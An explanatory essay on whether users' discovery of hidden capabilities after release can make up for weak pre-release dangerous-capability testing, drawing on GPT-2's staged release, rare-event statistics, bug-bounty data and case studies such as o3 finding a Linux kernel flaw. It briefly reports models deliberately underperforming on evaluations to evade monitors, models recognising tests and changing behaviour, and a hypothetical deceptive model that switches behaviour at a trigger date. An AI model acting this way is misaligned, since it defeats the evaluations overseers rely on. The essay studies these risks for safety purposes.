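# Relying on users to find an AI model's hidden capabilities after release

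## What iterative deployment is and what the argument claims

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models and using what the developer learns from real use to correct them and prepare the next one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has done the most to make the term familiar. Developers also test their models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, but those tests can miss some capabilities. One response is that these misses are tolerable because millions of users will soon find what the testers overlooked, and the developer can then fix the problem.

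### How a dangerous-capability test works

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a test of this kind for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Researchers first write down how a particular kind of person could cause severe harm with a model's help. They then choose tasks that stand in for the harmful activity, run the model on them, and compare its score with a threshold set in advance.

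A score below the threshold supports what the paper calls an "inability" case, an argument that the model is safe because it lacks the capability. The developer then adds no safeguards against that misuse, meaning measures such as trained refusal or a request filter that stop a model from giving help it could give. If the score is above the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and has a team of attackers try to get round them.

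A model's test score depends heavily on how hard the testers try. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists some techniques: prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they have chosen. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as training the model with five to twenty times the computing power. Testing that fails to bring out everything a model can do is called under-elicitation.

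A test gives a lower bound on a model's ability because testers try only a few of the possible elicitation methods. The model's ability at a task is the highest score it could reach under any method that anyone could use, while a test measures the highest score it reached under the methods the testers tried. Passing therefore shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or more computing time.

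The bound holds only if the test is clean, because the score may overstate the ability if the answers leaked into the training data. The tasks are also only stand-ins, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean much uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

A model can also score low because it deliberately underperforms. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for its flagship model, reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. OpenAI had set the model up to do this, so the result doesn't show that Astra does it habitually. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, notes that some models can now tell a test from real use and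 change their behaviour accordingly.

### Hidden capabilities, jailbreaks and unwanted behaviour

A hidden capability is something a released model can do that its pre-release tests did not show. Suppose testers judged a model unable to break into a well-defended network, but after release a user connects it to better tools and it breaks in. The user has found a hidden capability.

Suppose instead that the tests had shown this ability and the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests. A user who words a request so that the model complies has found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. In this case the developer knew what the model could do but overestimated the safeguard. Unwanted behaviour can occur without a hostile user. For example, a model working on a legitimate task might break into a network outside its assignment.

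These can move in different directions in the same model. By OpenAI's own tests, Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, but it also resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor and drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, makes a similar distinction. It scores a model's hazardous knowledge, its resistance to attack and the harmfulness of its answers in different units, with no combined total. Measuring only knowledge overstates the risk, since a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to give them. But a model that refuses most questions may give usable instructions in answer to the rest, so measuring only resistance understates the risk.

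A long public record of jailbreaks is rather weak evidence that users find hidden capabilities, because it mostly shows that users get past safeguards. But a model that refuses throughout a test may never show the underlying ability, and in that case users first discover the hidden capability through a jailbreak.

### From GPT-2 to a general policy

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to release the full model. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explained that people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate abuse or spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version instead. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision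 was right.

In May 2019 OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with about 345 million parameters, shared the two largest versions with selected partners, and called this process "staged release". For GPT-2, this meant publishing the models from smallest to largest, with time after each step to study the effects. The term now usually means giving access to a small or vetted group first and then gradually widening it, as OpenAI planned to do in 2026 with Astra's advanced cyber abilities.

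In August, OpenAI took the third step and released a version with 774 million parameters. Four research organisations were by then studying both that version and the unreleased full model, and OpenAI wrote that their findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan to publish the full model. Neither did, and OpenAI published it nine months after the first announcement. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of all threats. One of the four organisations, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that fine-tuned GPT-2 models could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

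GPT-2 is an awkward precedent for relying on users. Each stage released open weights, meaning parameters that anyone could download, copy, run and modify, so OpenAI could withhold the next version but could not take back one it had already released. The most pointed finding about misuse came from a chosen partner, not from the public. However, by the summer of 2019 outside programmers had built a code-completion tool on GPT-2, a use OpenAI had not listed among the model's applications in February.

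In June 2020 OpenAI changed its approach and began offering its next model, GPT-3, through an online interface. GPT-3 was therefore a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its developer's or a partner's servers, where the developer can change or end access. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned from two years of offering models this way. OpenAI had prepared mainly for disinformation campaigns, but the several hundred people or groups it caught and blocked for trying to abuse GPT-3 had far more varied aims, including spam promoting dubious medical products and the roleplaying of racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's outputs because earlier influence operations relied on long texts, but a pilot study later showed that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies.

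This is good evidence that real use teaches a developer things that forecasting does not, but weaker evidence that it reveals hidden capabilities. Nobody had doubted that GPT-3 could write an advertisement for a quack remedy, and the surprise was what people wanted from it. The count also covers only the actors OpenAI caught, and OpenAI asks in the post what kinds of incident it might still be failing to detect.

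OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab" and calls learning from real-world use a critical component of releasing safer systems over time.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which drew press criticism in March 2025, explains the reasoning behind iterative deployment by contrasting two views of progress. On the discontinuous view, AGI arrives at a single moment, when systems go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Experience with today's models then teaches little about AGI, and the only useful preparation is to practice by treating current systems with more caution than their apparent power requires. OpenAI writes that it took this approach with GPT-2. On the continuous view, which it now holds, AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn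 from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to this account of GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reports in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, which was consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. He wrote that none of the caution was based on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. He was more worried that treating the caution as a mistake would put the burden of proof on anyone with a concern, who would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" to stop the company from shipping.

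Brundage has a stake in this history because he co-wrote the 2019 announcement and is the first-named author on the 2022 lessons. But the documents mostly support his account. The reasons OpenAI gave in February 2019 were spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which depends on a sudden leap to AGI. His account of the sequence of events is a little generous to OpenAI. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI first withheld the full model, promising in February only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and moved to a staged release in May.

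Others questioned the continuous view itself. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told *Fortune* that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would follow that pattern. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for present models, with proper precautions, but expects abrupt changes at which existing safety measures stop working. He argues that the concerns about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight, and that the point of releasing it in steps was to test them while OpenAI could still turn the model off. However, OpenAI could not turn off the versions of GPT-2 it had already published, so that last point fits hosted models much better.

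### The argument in premises

Stated in full, the argument that users will make up for weak testing has five premises.

1. Users, taken together, search far more widely than testers do: they try more prompts, more tools and more purposes.
2. They therefore find a hidden capability soon after release. The time from release until someone first shows the capability is the discovery lag.
3. The developer learns of the finding. The time this takes is the reporting lag.
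4. The developer can then block the capability or withdraw it. The time from knowing to doing so is the correction time.
5. The harm done meanwhile is bearable. "Meanwhile" is the exposure window, the sum of the discovery lag, the reporting lag and the correction time.

The conclusion is that under-elicitation matters only where harm happens so quickly, or is so hard to reverse, that even a short period of exposure is too long.

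The argument depends on every premise, and being fast at one step does not make up for being slow at another. If, hypothetically, discovery took 90 days, reporting 10 and correction 5, a capability would go uncorrected for 105 days, and halving the correction time would shorten that by only about 2%. The argument also assumes that the people who discover a capability will report it. Someone who finds a dangerous capability and means to use it has no reason to tell the developer, who must then notice the misuse on its own.

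OpenAI asserts some of this argument. It comes close to the premise about wide search when it writes that it cannot predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology. It comes closer in the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, where it describes the release as a research preview, reports that it is still exploring the model's capabilities, and hopes to see uses it had not expected. OpenAI also asserts that it can monitor hosted models for misuse and act on it, which covers correction and much of how the developer learns of a finding.

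The word "soon" is a reconstruction, since these statements give no figure for how long users take to find what testers missed. The claim that the interim harm is bearable is also mostly reconstructed. OpenAI implies it for the models it has chosen to release, but it also expects that some future model may carry risks that outweigh its benefits, and it suggests releasing such a model only in constrained settings or to trusted users. The conclusion is entirely reconstructed. OpenAI continues to test before release and describes assessment before and after deployment as parts of one process, so it would be unfair to attribute to the company the view that testers may relax.

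### The case against waiting

Shah and colleagues accept the continuous view, or something near it, but still oppose learning about the worst risks from experience. They assume that general capability will not make large jumps if computing power and research effort increase gradually. Even so, they write that severe risks need a different approach from most others because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do. A developer has to prepare its safeguards before there is clear evidence of the capability that would make them necessary.

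Their own procedure depends heavily on the tests. In an inability case, a low score justifies having no safeguards, so the developer releases an under-elicited model with nothing in place against the misuse in question. They add that a bad actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. Elicitation methods also keep improving after release. If someone later finds a prompt, tool or fine-tuning recipe that lifts the same model over the threshold, the developer will have released it without sufficient safeguards, even though the model has not changed and the testers may have done competent work by the standards of their time.

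METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggests adding a safety margin to test results to allow for such later enhancements, whether by the developer or by outsiders who have stolen the weights. A margin helps if later gains are modest. But Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the possibility that methods for further training a model, or the software built around it, could improve so radically that models already published become more dangerous than anyone judged them to be.

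The argument from users and the DeepMind paper are closer on severe harm than they first appear, because harm that is fast or irreversible is already excluded from the argument. But this exception is hard to apply. Before release, a developer has to decide which of the capabilities it may have missed could cause such harm, and its main evidence about what the model can do comes from the same tests that may have missed them.

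## Why many users find what a few testers miss

A developer tests a model thousands of times before release, and the public then uses it many millions of times. This difference almost guarantees that users will find some hidden capabilities early, but it helps very little with others.

### The chance of seeing a rare event

Suppose a model gives a certain output with probability p each time someone uses it, and that the uses are independent of one another. The chance that the output fails to appear in one use is 1 − p, and the chance that it fails to appear in all of n uses is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

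1 − (1 − p)^n.

When p is small, this is very close to 1 − e^(−pn), so the result depends on pn, the expected number of appearances. If an output appears once in a million conversations, a developer who runs 100,000 test conversations can expect 0.1 appearances and has about a 9.5% chance of seeing the output at least once. If users then have 100 million conversations a day with the released model, the output appears about 100 times a day.

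The figure of 100 million is an assumption, though not an extravagant one. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a research summary from the developer of the Claude models, contrasts the thousands of examples in a typical test with the billions of queries that a released model might process every day. At the assumed volume, the formula gives these values:

| Chance per conversation | Chance of at least one appearance in 100,000 tests | Expected appearances per day in 100 million conversations |
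|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1% | 1 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001% | 0.01 |

Users have a large advantage over testers in the middle rows of the table. Testers would have seen the outputs in the top rows anyway, and even the public has to wait to see those in the bottom rows.

The same formula shows how much a developer can conclude from tests in which a capability never appears. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of n clean trials satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n trials without an event, they can say with 95% confidence that its probability is below about 3/n. So after 100,000 clean tests, the rate could still be about three in 100,000, which would mean 3,000 appearances a day across 100 million daily conversations.

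Drug safety specialists have the same problem, since a side effect may be discovered only once a drug is on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they use the rule of three to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in the trials had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for reviewers of medical studies, also recommends asking how thoroughly the studies looked for side effects. That question matters at least as much for AI, because the upper limit applies only to the kind of trial the testers ran. If 100,000 half-hearted attempts at a task all fail, the result limits how often half-hearted attempts succeed, but not how often more serious attempts would.

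The formula gives the time until the output first appears. Discovery can take longer, because someone still has to recognise the output. A hundred people a day might receive a correct answer to a difficult technical question without being able to tell it from a wrong one.

### Extrapolating from a small test

Developers can partly make up for running fewer queries than users by estimating, before release, how risk grows with the number of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this. Because a query that failed once may still work when repeated, the paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, the elicitation probability is about 0.1%, and someone who repeats the prompt 3,000 times has a 95% chance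 of getting past the refusal at least once.

Since queries differ, each query i needs its own probability of success, p_i, in place of the formula's single p. The chance that at least one of n queries succeeds is then 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), or one minus the product of the queries' chances of failure. A few unusually effective queries often account for much of this chance. But Jones and colleagues found that it could also be high when no single query worked often, because many small chances added up.

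The forecast therefore depends on how effective the best queries in a large deployment will be, which the developer has to infer from a small sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the sample. For each score, they estimate the average number of queries needed to find one at least that effective. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect a roughly straight line when the scores are plotted against the logarithm of that number. The researchers fit the line and extend it to numbers of queries they have not tested.

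Their main experiment used requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude with its refusals removed wrote 100,000 queries. From samples of up to 1,000, the researchers forecast the elicitation probability of the most effective query among tens of thousands of others, then compared it with the actual value. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. Forecasts that are too low matter because they give a developer false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for a simpler statistical baseline.

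They also tested whether any of 100,000 standing instructions would make a model choose, for example, the power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Here the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is still far more informative than knowing only that a test found nothing. The main doubt is how far the line can be extended. The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, but a billion real queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000 test queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. In the misuse experiment, the rare event was mostly a failure to refuse. Nobody doubted that the models knew how chlorine gas forms, so the results are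 more relevant to jailbreaks than to hidden capabilities.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a different shortcut that makes the rare output more common. The researchers alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered version, and use importance sampling, a standard statistical correction, to estimate the original model's rate. With 500 samples they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would take about 10,000 answers to produce one such case on average.

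These methods help most with behaviour that a developer already knows to look for. A developer can look for unexpected behaviour by replaying old conversations on a new model. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) concede in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million. The formula gives a 9.5% chance that it would appear at least once.

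### What bug hunters show about new searchers

Users also try different things from testers and from one another. Bug bounties, programmes through which many companies pay outsiders to report security flaws in their software, provide useful data on how much this matters.

Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, give a theory of how a program's failure rate falls with testing. If a fraction E of random tests would trigger a particular bug, the bug survives t tests with probability e^(−Et), which falls exponentially. But a large program contains many bugs with very different values of E. Testing removes the common ones early and leaves the rare ones, so the program's overall failure rate falls only as k/t, where k is a constant. Going from 1,000 tests to 2,000 halves the failure rate, and halving it again takes another 2,000 tests.

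Brady and colleagues add an observation from their own experience of software development. A debugging team improves a program quickly at first but soon reaches diminishing returns. A new tester who takes over the program then often finds several important bugs quite quickly, because the first team had concentrated on the uses it expected and the areas it understood. They therefore suggest that different testers should work in parallel instead of one after another. This argument is the best theoretical support for the premise that users search more widely than testers, because it depends on the variety of the searchers and not just on their number.

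Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, checked the idea against 35 public bug bounties on the HackerOne platform. Most discoveries came within weeks of a programme's launch. The rate then declined roughly as 1/t^0.4, so in week 100 it would still be about 16% of the rate in week one. The number of bugs grew as h^1.10 for h researchers, so twice as many people found slightly more than twice as many bugs. Each person could expect to find only a limited number in any one programme, but new people kept finding bugs after the earlier ones had run out of ideas.

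The relation between the number of researchers and the number of bugs found may look neater than it is. The data cover only paid rewards, so they seem to leave out anyone who searched and found nothing, and a program with more bugs may also attract more researchers. A second cause of the early rush is that researchers leave old bounty programmes for new ones, where the easy bugs are still available. If users of AI models behave similarly, they will search a model less once its successor comes out, even though the older model may remain in use.

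*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence on how soon a second person would find the same flaw as the first, based on more than 30,000 reports of flaws in the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. In the versions that ordinary people use, a different person independently reported the same flaw in only 8.6% of cases for Chromium and 9.3% for Firefox. Most of these second reports came in the first days after the original, and the rest were spread over a long period. Atefi and colleagues infer that a limited pool of flaws is quick to find, and that others may remain hidden for a long time.

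The percentages are low partly because nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed, and the average fix took 81 days in Chromium and 74 in Firefox. Programmes also rarely pay for duplicates, so some second finders may have kept quiet. Still, most flaws had only one known finder, even though the browsers had a very large public and over a thousand outside reporters between them. If that person had not looked, the flaw might well have stayed hidden much longer.

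### Who searches, and for what

The bug-bounty evidence also shows that few people find the flaws. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million that year to just over 700 researchers across all its reward programmes. That averages roughly $24,000 each, and 700 people are a tiny fraction of those who use Google's products.

Money affects what people report. In July 2024 Google raised its bug bounty rewards for the most serious flaws by up to 200%. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, found that the company then received more high-value reports. Experienced researchers turned to the more serious flaws. The number of newcomers did not rise, but a few of them were highly productive. A few people with the right skills and a good reason to look therefore made a difference that the far larger number of ordinary users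 had not.

People ordinarily use an AI model to get help with their own tasks, not to search for hidden capabilities. Someone who asks for help with an essay or a spreadsheet tests only how well the model does those tasks, and a hundred million such conversations reveal almost nothing about whether it can break into a well-defended network. To find that ability, a user has to want it, know enough to divide the job into sensible steps, and be able to tell whether the result works. The same is true of biological misuse, where few users could judge the answer.

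Honest searchers may also look in different places from hostile ones. Atefi and colleagues identified 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. These most often affected a component in which outside bug hunters had reported relatively few flaws. Eighteen cases are too few to generalise from, as the researchers acknowledge, but they are a reason not to assume that friendly users will find everything an attacker would want.

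### Capabilities that wait for a technique

The formula assumes that p is above zero from the day of release. This is reasonable for a rare output to an ordinary request, which only requires repeating the request enough times, but wrong for a capability that appears only when someone uses a method nobody has invented yet. Until someone invents that method, p is effectively zero, and 100 million conversations in a day would all fail to reveal the capability.

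The discovery lag for such a capability is the time until someone invents the method plus the time until someone applies it to the right task. More users may shorten the time to invention if they experiment, but the inventor might equally be a researcher working on another model. Once the method is public, anyone can try it on many tasks and models, so several capabilities may be discovered close together after a long period with no discoveries. The length of that period cannot be calculated, and only past cases can help in estimating it.

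Some elicitation methods are also out of reach for most users. Writing a cleverer prompt takes no special equipment, but connecting a model to hacking tools, or running many copies that check one another's work, takes engineering and money. Users can fine-tune a hosted model only if its developer offers that option. The number of people who could make a discovery this way may be thousands of times smaller than the number who chat with the model.

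A change in circumstances can reveal hidden behaviour, just as a new technique can. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No amount of sampling before then would reveal the change in behaviour, although it might be common afterwards. Williams and colleagues raise a more everyday version of the problem, warning that old conversations may not reveal risks that arise from a new model's added tools and powers. Early public use has a similar limit, because users cannot test a model with tools that do not exist yet.

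### What refusals hide from honest users

Safeguards make the search even more uneven. When a model refuses a request, the user doesn't learn whether it could have helped. An honest user who asks about a dangerous subject usually stops after a refusal. The people who keep trying have a strong reason to. They include paid researchers and hobbyists who publish what they find, but also people who want to use the answer.

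Outside evaluators can have the same trouble. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI testing by companies and independent groups in early 2025. The independent groups, including METR and the British government's institute, mainly tested models with safeguards on, possibly because the developers gave them no other access. A model could score low on such a test because it refused to answer or because it lacked the ability.

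Testers can mistake a model's refusal for inability even when they intend to test it without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues cite an assessment in which Meta, the company behind the Llama models, described some models as running "without guardrails", although those models still refused requests. They recommend that developers test a version that complies with every request it can fulfil, then test the version with safeguards separately.

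When a capability lies behind a refusal, a few testers inside the company may find what millions of users miss, because a developer can remove the refusals and examine the underlying model directly. Ordinary users of a hosted model can't do this. Attackers have more options than honest users, though. Bowen and colleagues cite research showing that people can get round the checks on fine-tuning services and use those services to restore behaviour that the developer had trained away.

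### An expected wait of 100 days

To allow for uneven search, one can replace p with s × q, where s is the share of conversations that are skilled attempts at the dangerous task and q is the share of those attempts that succeed. With N conversations a day, the expected number of successes a day is N × s × q, and the expected wait for the first is 1/(N × s × q) days.

Suppose one conversation in ten million is a skilled attempt, and one skilled attempt in a thousand succeeds. With 100 million conversations a day, users would make ten skilled attempts a day and succeed once every 100 days on average. At the same volume of use, the one-in-a-million output appeared 100 times a day.

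The wait could be much shorter or longer than the average. If the attempts are independent, there is an even chance of a success within about 69 days, but a 37% chance of none by day 100 and a 5% chance of none by day 300. Refusals lengthen the wait. If half the skilled attempts come from honest people who give up at the first refusal, the expected wait doubles to 200 days, and the person who eventually succeeds is less likely to report it.

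Under these assumptions, a small team could beat the public. Ten skilled testers making ten attempts each per day would expect a success in ten days, because they would make ten times as many serious attempts as all the users combined. This comparison somewhat overstates the testers' advantage, because people with the same training and habits tend to repeat one another's failures, as Brady and colleagues would predict, while the public's ten attempts a day may come from ten quite different people. Still, the comparison suggests that the number and variety of skilled attempts is a better measure of a search than the number of users.

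The success rate is also what a developer is least likely to know. Suppose it is equally likely to be one in 100 or one in 100,000. The expected wait for a discovery is ten days at the higher rate and 10,000 days, or about 27 years, at the lower one. Each week without a discovery makes the lower rate more probable. After 100 such days, users would have held ten billion conversations, but only 1,000 of those would have been skilled attempts. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures show only that a skilled attempt succeeds less than about three times in a thousand, which is not strong evidence that the capability does not exist.

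## How long capabilities have stayed hidden

Past cases give some idea of whether users find hidden capabilities quickly enough to be relied on. The time between a model's release and the first public demonstration of a capability is an upper limit on how long users took to find it, because someone may have found it earlier and kept quiet. Developers also rarely publish everything they tested, so they may already have known about some of these capabilities.

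### Chess on the day of release

OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September 2023. Unlike the chat models behind ChatGPT, it was a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. At 23:27 UTC that day, Grant Slatton (2023) posted that it could play chess at about 1,800 Elo, a rating typical of a good club player. In his games, it beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting he estimated at 1,700 Elo and lost at one he estimated at 2,000.

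Slatton had already tried this with GPT-4. He gave it long instructions and descriptions of the board and asked it to reason step by step, but it still lost badly to a program that looked one move ahead. He gave the new model little more than the moves so far, laid out like the record of a grandmaster's game. Other users soon repeated the result. One had the new model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

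The layout matters because the model predicts how a game record would continue, and does not try to win. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) showed this with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. The model replied with the same terrible move, as people who play that opening often do. Carlini also gave the model positions from chess puzzles, reached through strange but legal sequences of moves. The model did only about half as well on these, either because it was imitating weak players or because it had lost track of the board. A tester who presented the positions in an unnatural way would therefore have underrated the model.

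The model had almost certainly learned chess in training. According to an OpenAI paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included chess games, all from players rated 1,800 or higher. That paper concerns a different model, but it makes it likely that the new prompt revealed an existing ability. OpenAI may have known about this ability. Slatton mentions an earlier claim that GPT-4 played at about 1,800, and another user pointed out that someone had added a chess test to OpenAI's public collection of evaluations six months before.

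A lag of a few hours is the best possible result for the argument, but it was that short in large part because of work people had done on earlier models. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post that predates the new model, reported that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1,000 when correctly prompted. At the time, ChatGPT was better known for videos in which it made illegal moves. So when OpenAI released the new model, several people had a test and a prompt ready.

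The ability to play chess well stayed hidden for longer in a later model, GPT-4o, a chat model that OpenAI released in May 2024. In November, the blogger Dynomight reported that most language models were terrible at chess and that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was the exception. About a week later, according to Willison, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play almost as well as the older model. The two most effective changes were to include three examples of good answers and to have the model repeat the whole list of moves before choosing the next one. Finding the ability took about six months from release, although players had known for over a year that the format of the prompt made a large difference.

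### Locating photographs with o3

OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 16 April 2025. Ten days later, *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining* (Willison, 2025) described giving it a photograph without obvious landmarks and the prompt "Guess where this photo was taken". Around the same time, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, o3 identified the exact place, Marina State Beach in California, with no further questions.

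*The famous O3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, a 2026 article, claims that nobody noticed this ability in the two weeks before Piper's post. Willison's post shows that the ability went unnoticed for at most ten days, and possibly less, since users may have been trying it from the start.

The ability was real but uneven. Sam Patterson, who plays the location-guessing game GeoGuessr at master level, competed with o3 over five rounds. Willison reports that o3 made the better guess in only two rounds but narrowly won on points, because those two guesses were so close to the correct locations. Patterson also put false coordinates in a photograph's metadata, and o3 detected that they did not fit the scene. But five rounds is a small sample, and the readers' tests in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* include some large errors. In one, o3 placed a New Jersey amusement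 park in Southern California, 3,800 kilometres away. It did best at places that tourists often photograph, such as Piper's beach.

Users also disagreed about how to get the best performance. Piper had published a very long prompt, and The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, held that o3 played much worse without it, though still more than decently. The 2026 article, as its title indicates, disputes that the prompt helped. If it didn't, many people shared a technique that nobody had properly tested. Users can quickly notice an ability without working out how strong it is or what brings it out, and a developer would need to know both to judge the risk.

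This discovery took almost no skill, because anyone with a photograph could try it and would usually know the right answer. But a stalker could have used the same one-line prompt to look for a stranger's home.

### A flaw in the Linux kernel

Another discovery with o3 took an expert, the security researcher Sean Heelan (2025). On 22 May 2025, 36 days after the model's release, he announced in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, in a component called ksmbd that shares files over a network. He had used o3 through OpenAI's ordinary programming interface, without connecting it to tools or building software around it.

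The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after freeing it. To find it, o3 had to work out how simultaneous connections to the server might share the same object, and how one could free it while another still had access. Willison quotes Heelan as writing that, as far as he knew, this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of that kind.

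Heelan came across the new flaw while using a similar one to measure how good o3 was. He had found the earlier flaw by hand, in the code that checks a user's identity. According to *AI discovers Linux zero day*, an account of the work by the podcast network TWiT, o3 found the known flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 3, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan then gave o3 much more of the code at once, and it found the known flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But among the other answers he noticed a report of a second flaw, which was new to him.

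With success rates this low, a short test can easily miss the capability. At 8 in 100, a tester who ran the task ten times would have about a 43% chance of seeing only failures. For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the chance would be about 74%. Heelan detected the capability because he did a hundred runs and could tell a real flaw from the many false reports.

The results for Claude Sonnet 3.7 also point to a longer lag. Anthropic released the model in February 2025, about three months before Heelan's test showed that it could sometimes find a flaw of this kind, and he was mainly interested in a competitor's model. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for o3, because Heelan already knew about the flaw and chose the code that the model examined.

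The 36 days for o3 include some time when Heelan already knew of the capability. The flaw had been fixed by the time he published, and security researchers commonly keep a finding private until there is a fix. An attacker would have had no reason to publish, so there might have been no discovery on record by this date.

### Step-by-step reasoning and the value of a technique

Users found one of the most useful prompting techniques soon after GPT-3's release, but researchers took much longer to describe and measure it. OpenAI put GPT-3 online in June 2020. In July, users of GPT-3 and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on it, publicly posted examples of the model solving arithmetic problems step by step. In 2021 Nye and colleagues had a language model write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before giving its answer, which helped it do arithmetic and predict what a computer program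 would do. In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes a few problems worked through step by step and the model then writes out its own reasoning in the same way. This requires no further training, so ordinary users had been able to do something similar in 2020.

Users therefore found the technique within weeks of GPT-3's release, but the first of these papers came about a year and a half after the release. The users' examples showed that the technique could work, but not how much it helped or on which tasks. A developer who waited for papers like these would have learned of the technique more than a year after users had posted it.

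Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure how much such techniques are worth. A ten-point gain on a mathematics test and a ten-point gain on a general knowledge test may mean quite different things. The paper therefore converts each gain into the extra computing power that a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

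1. Take a model trained with computing power C and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

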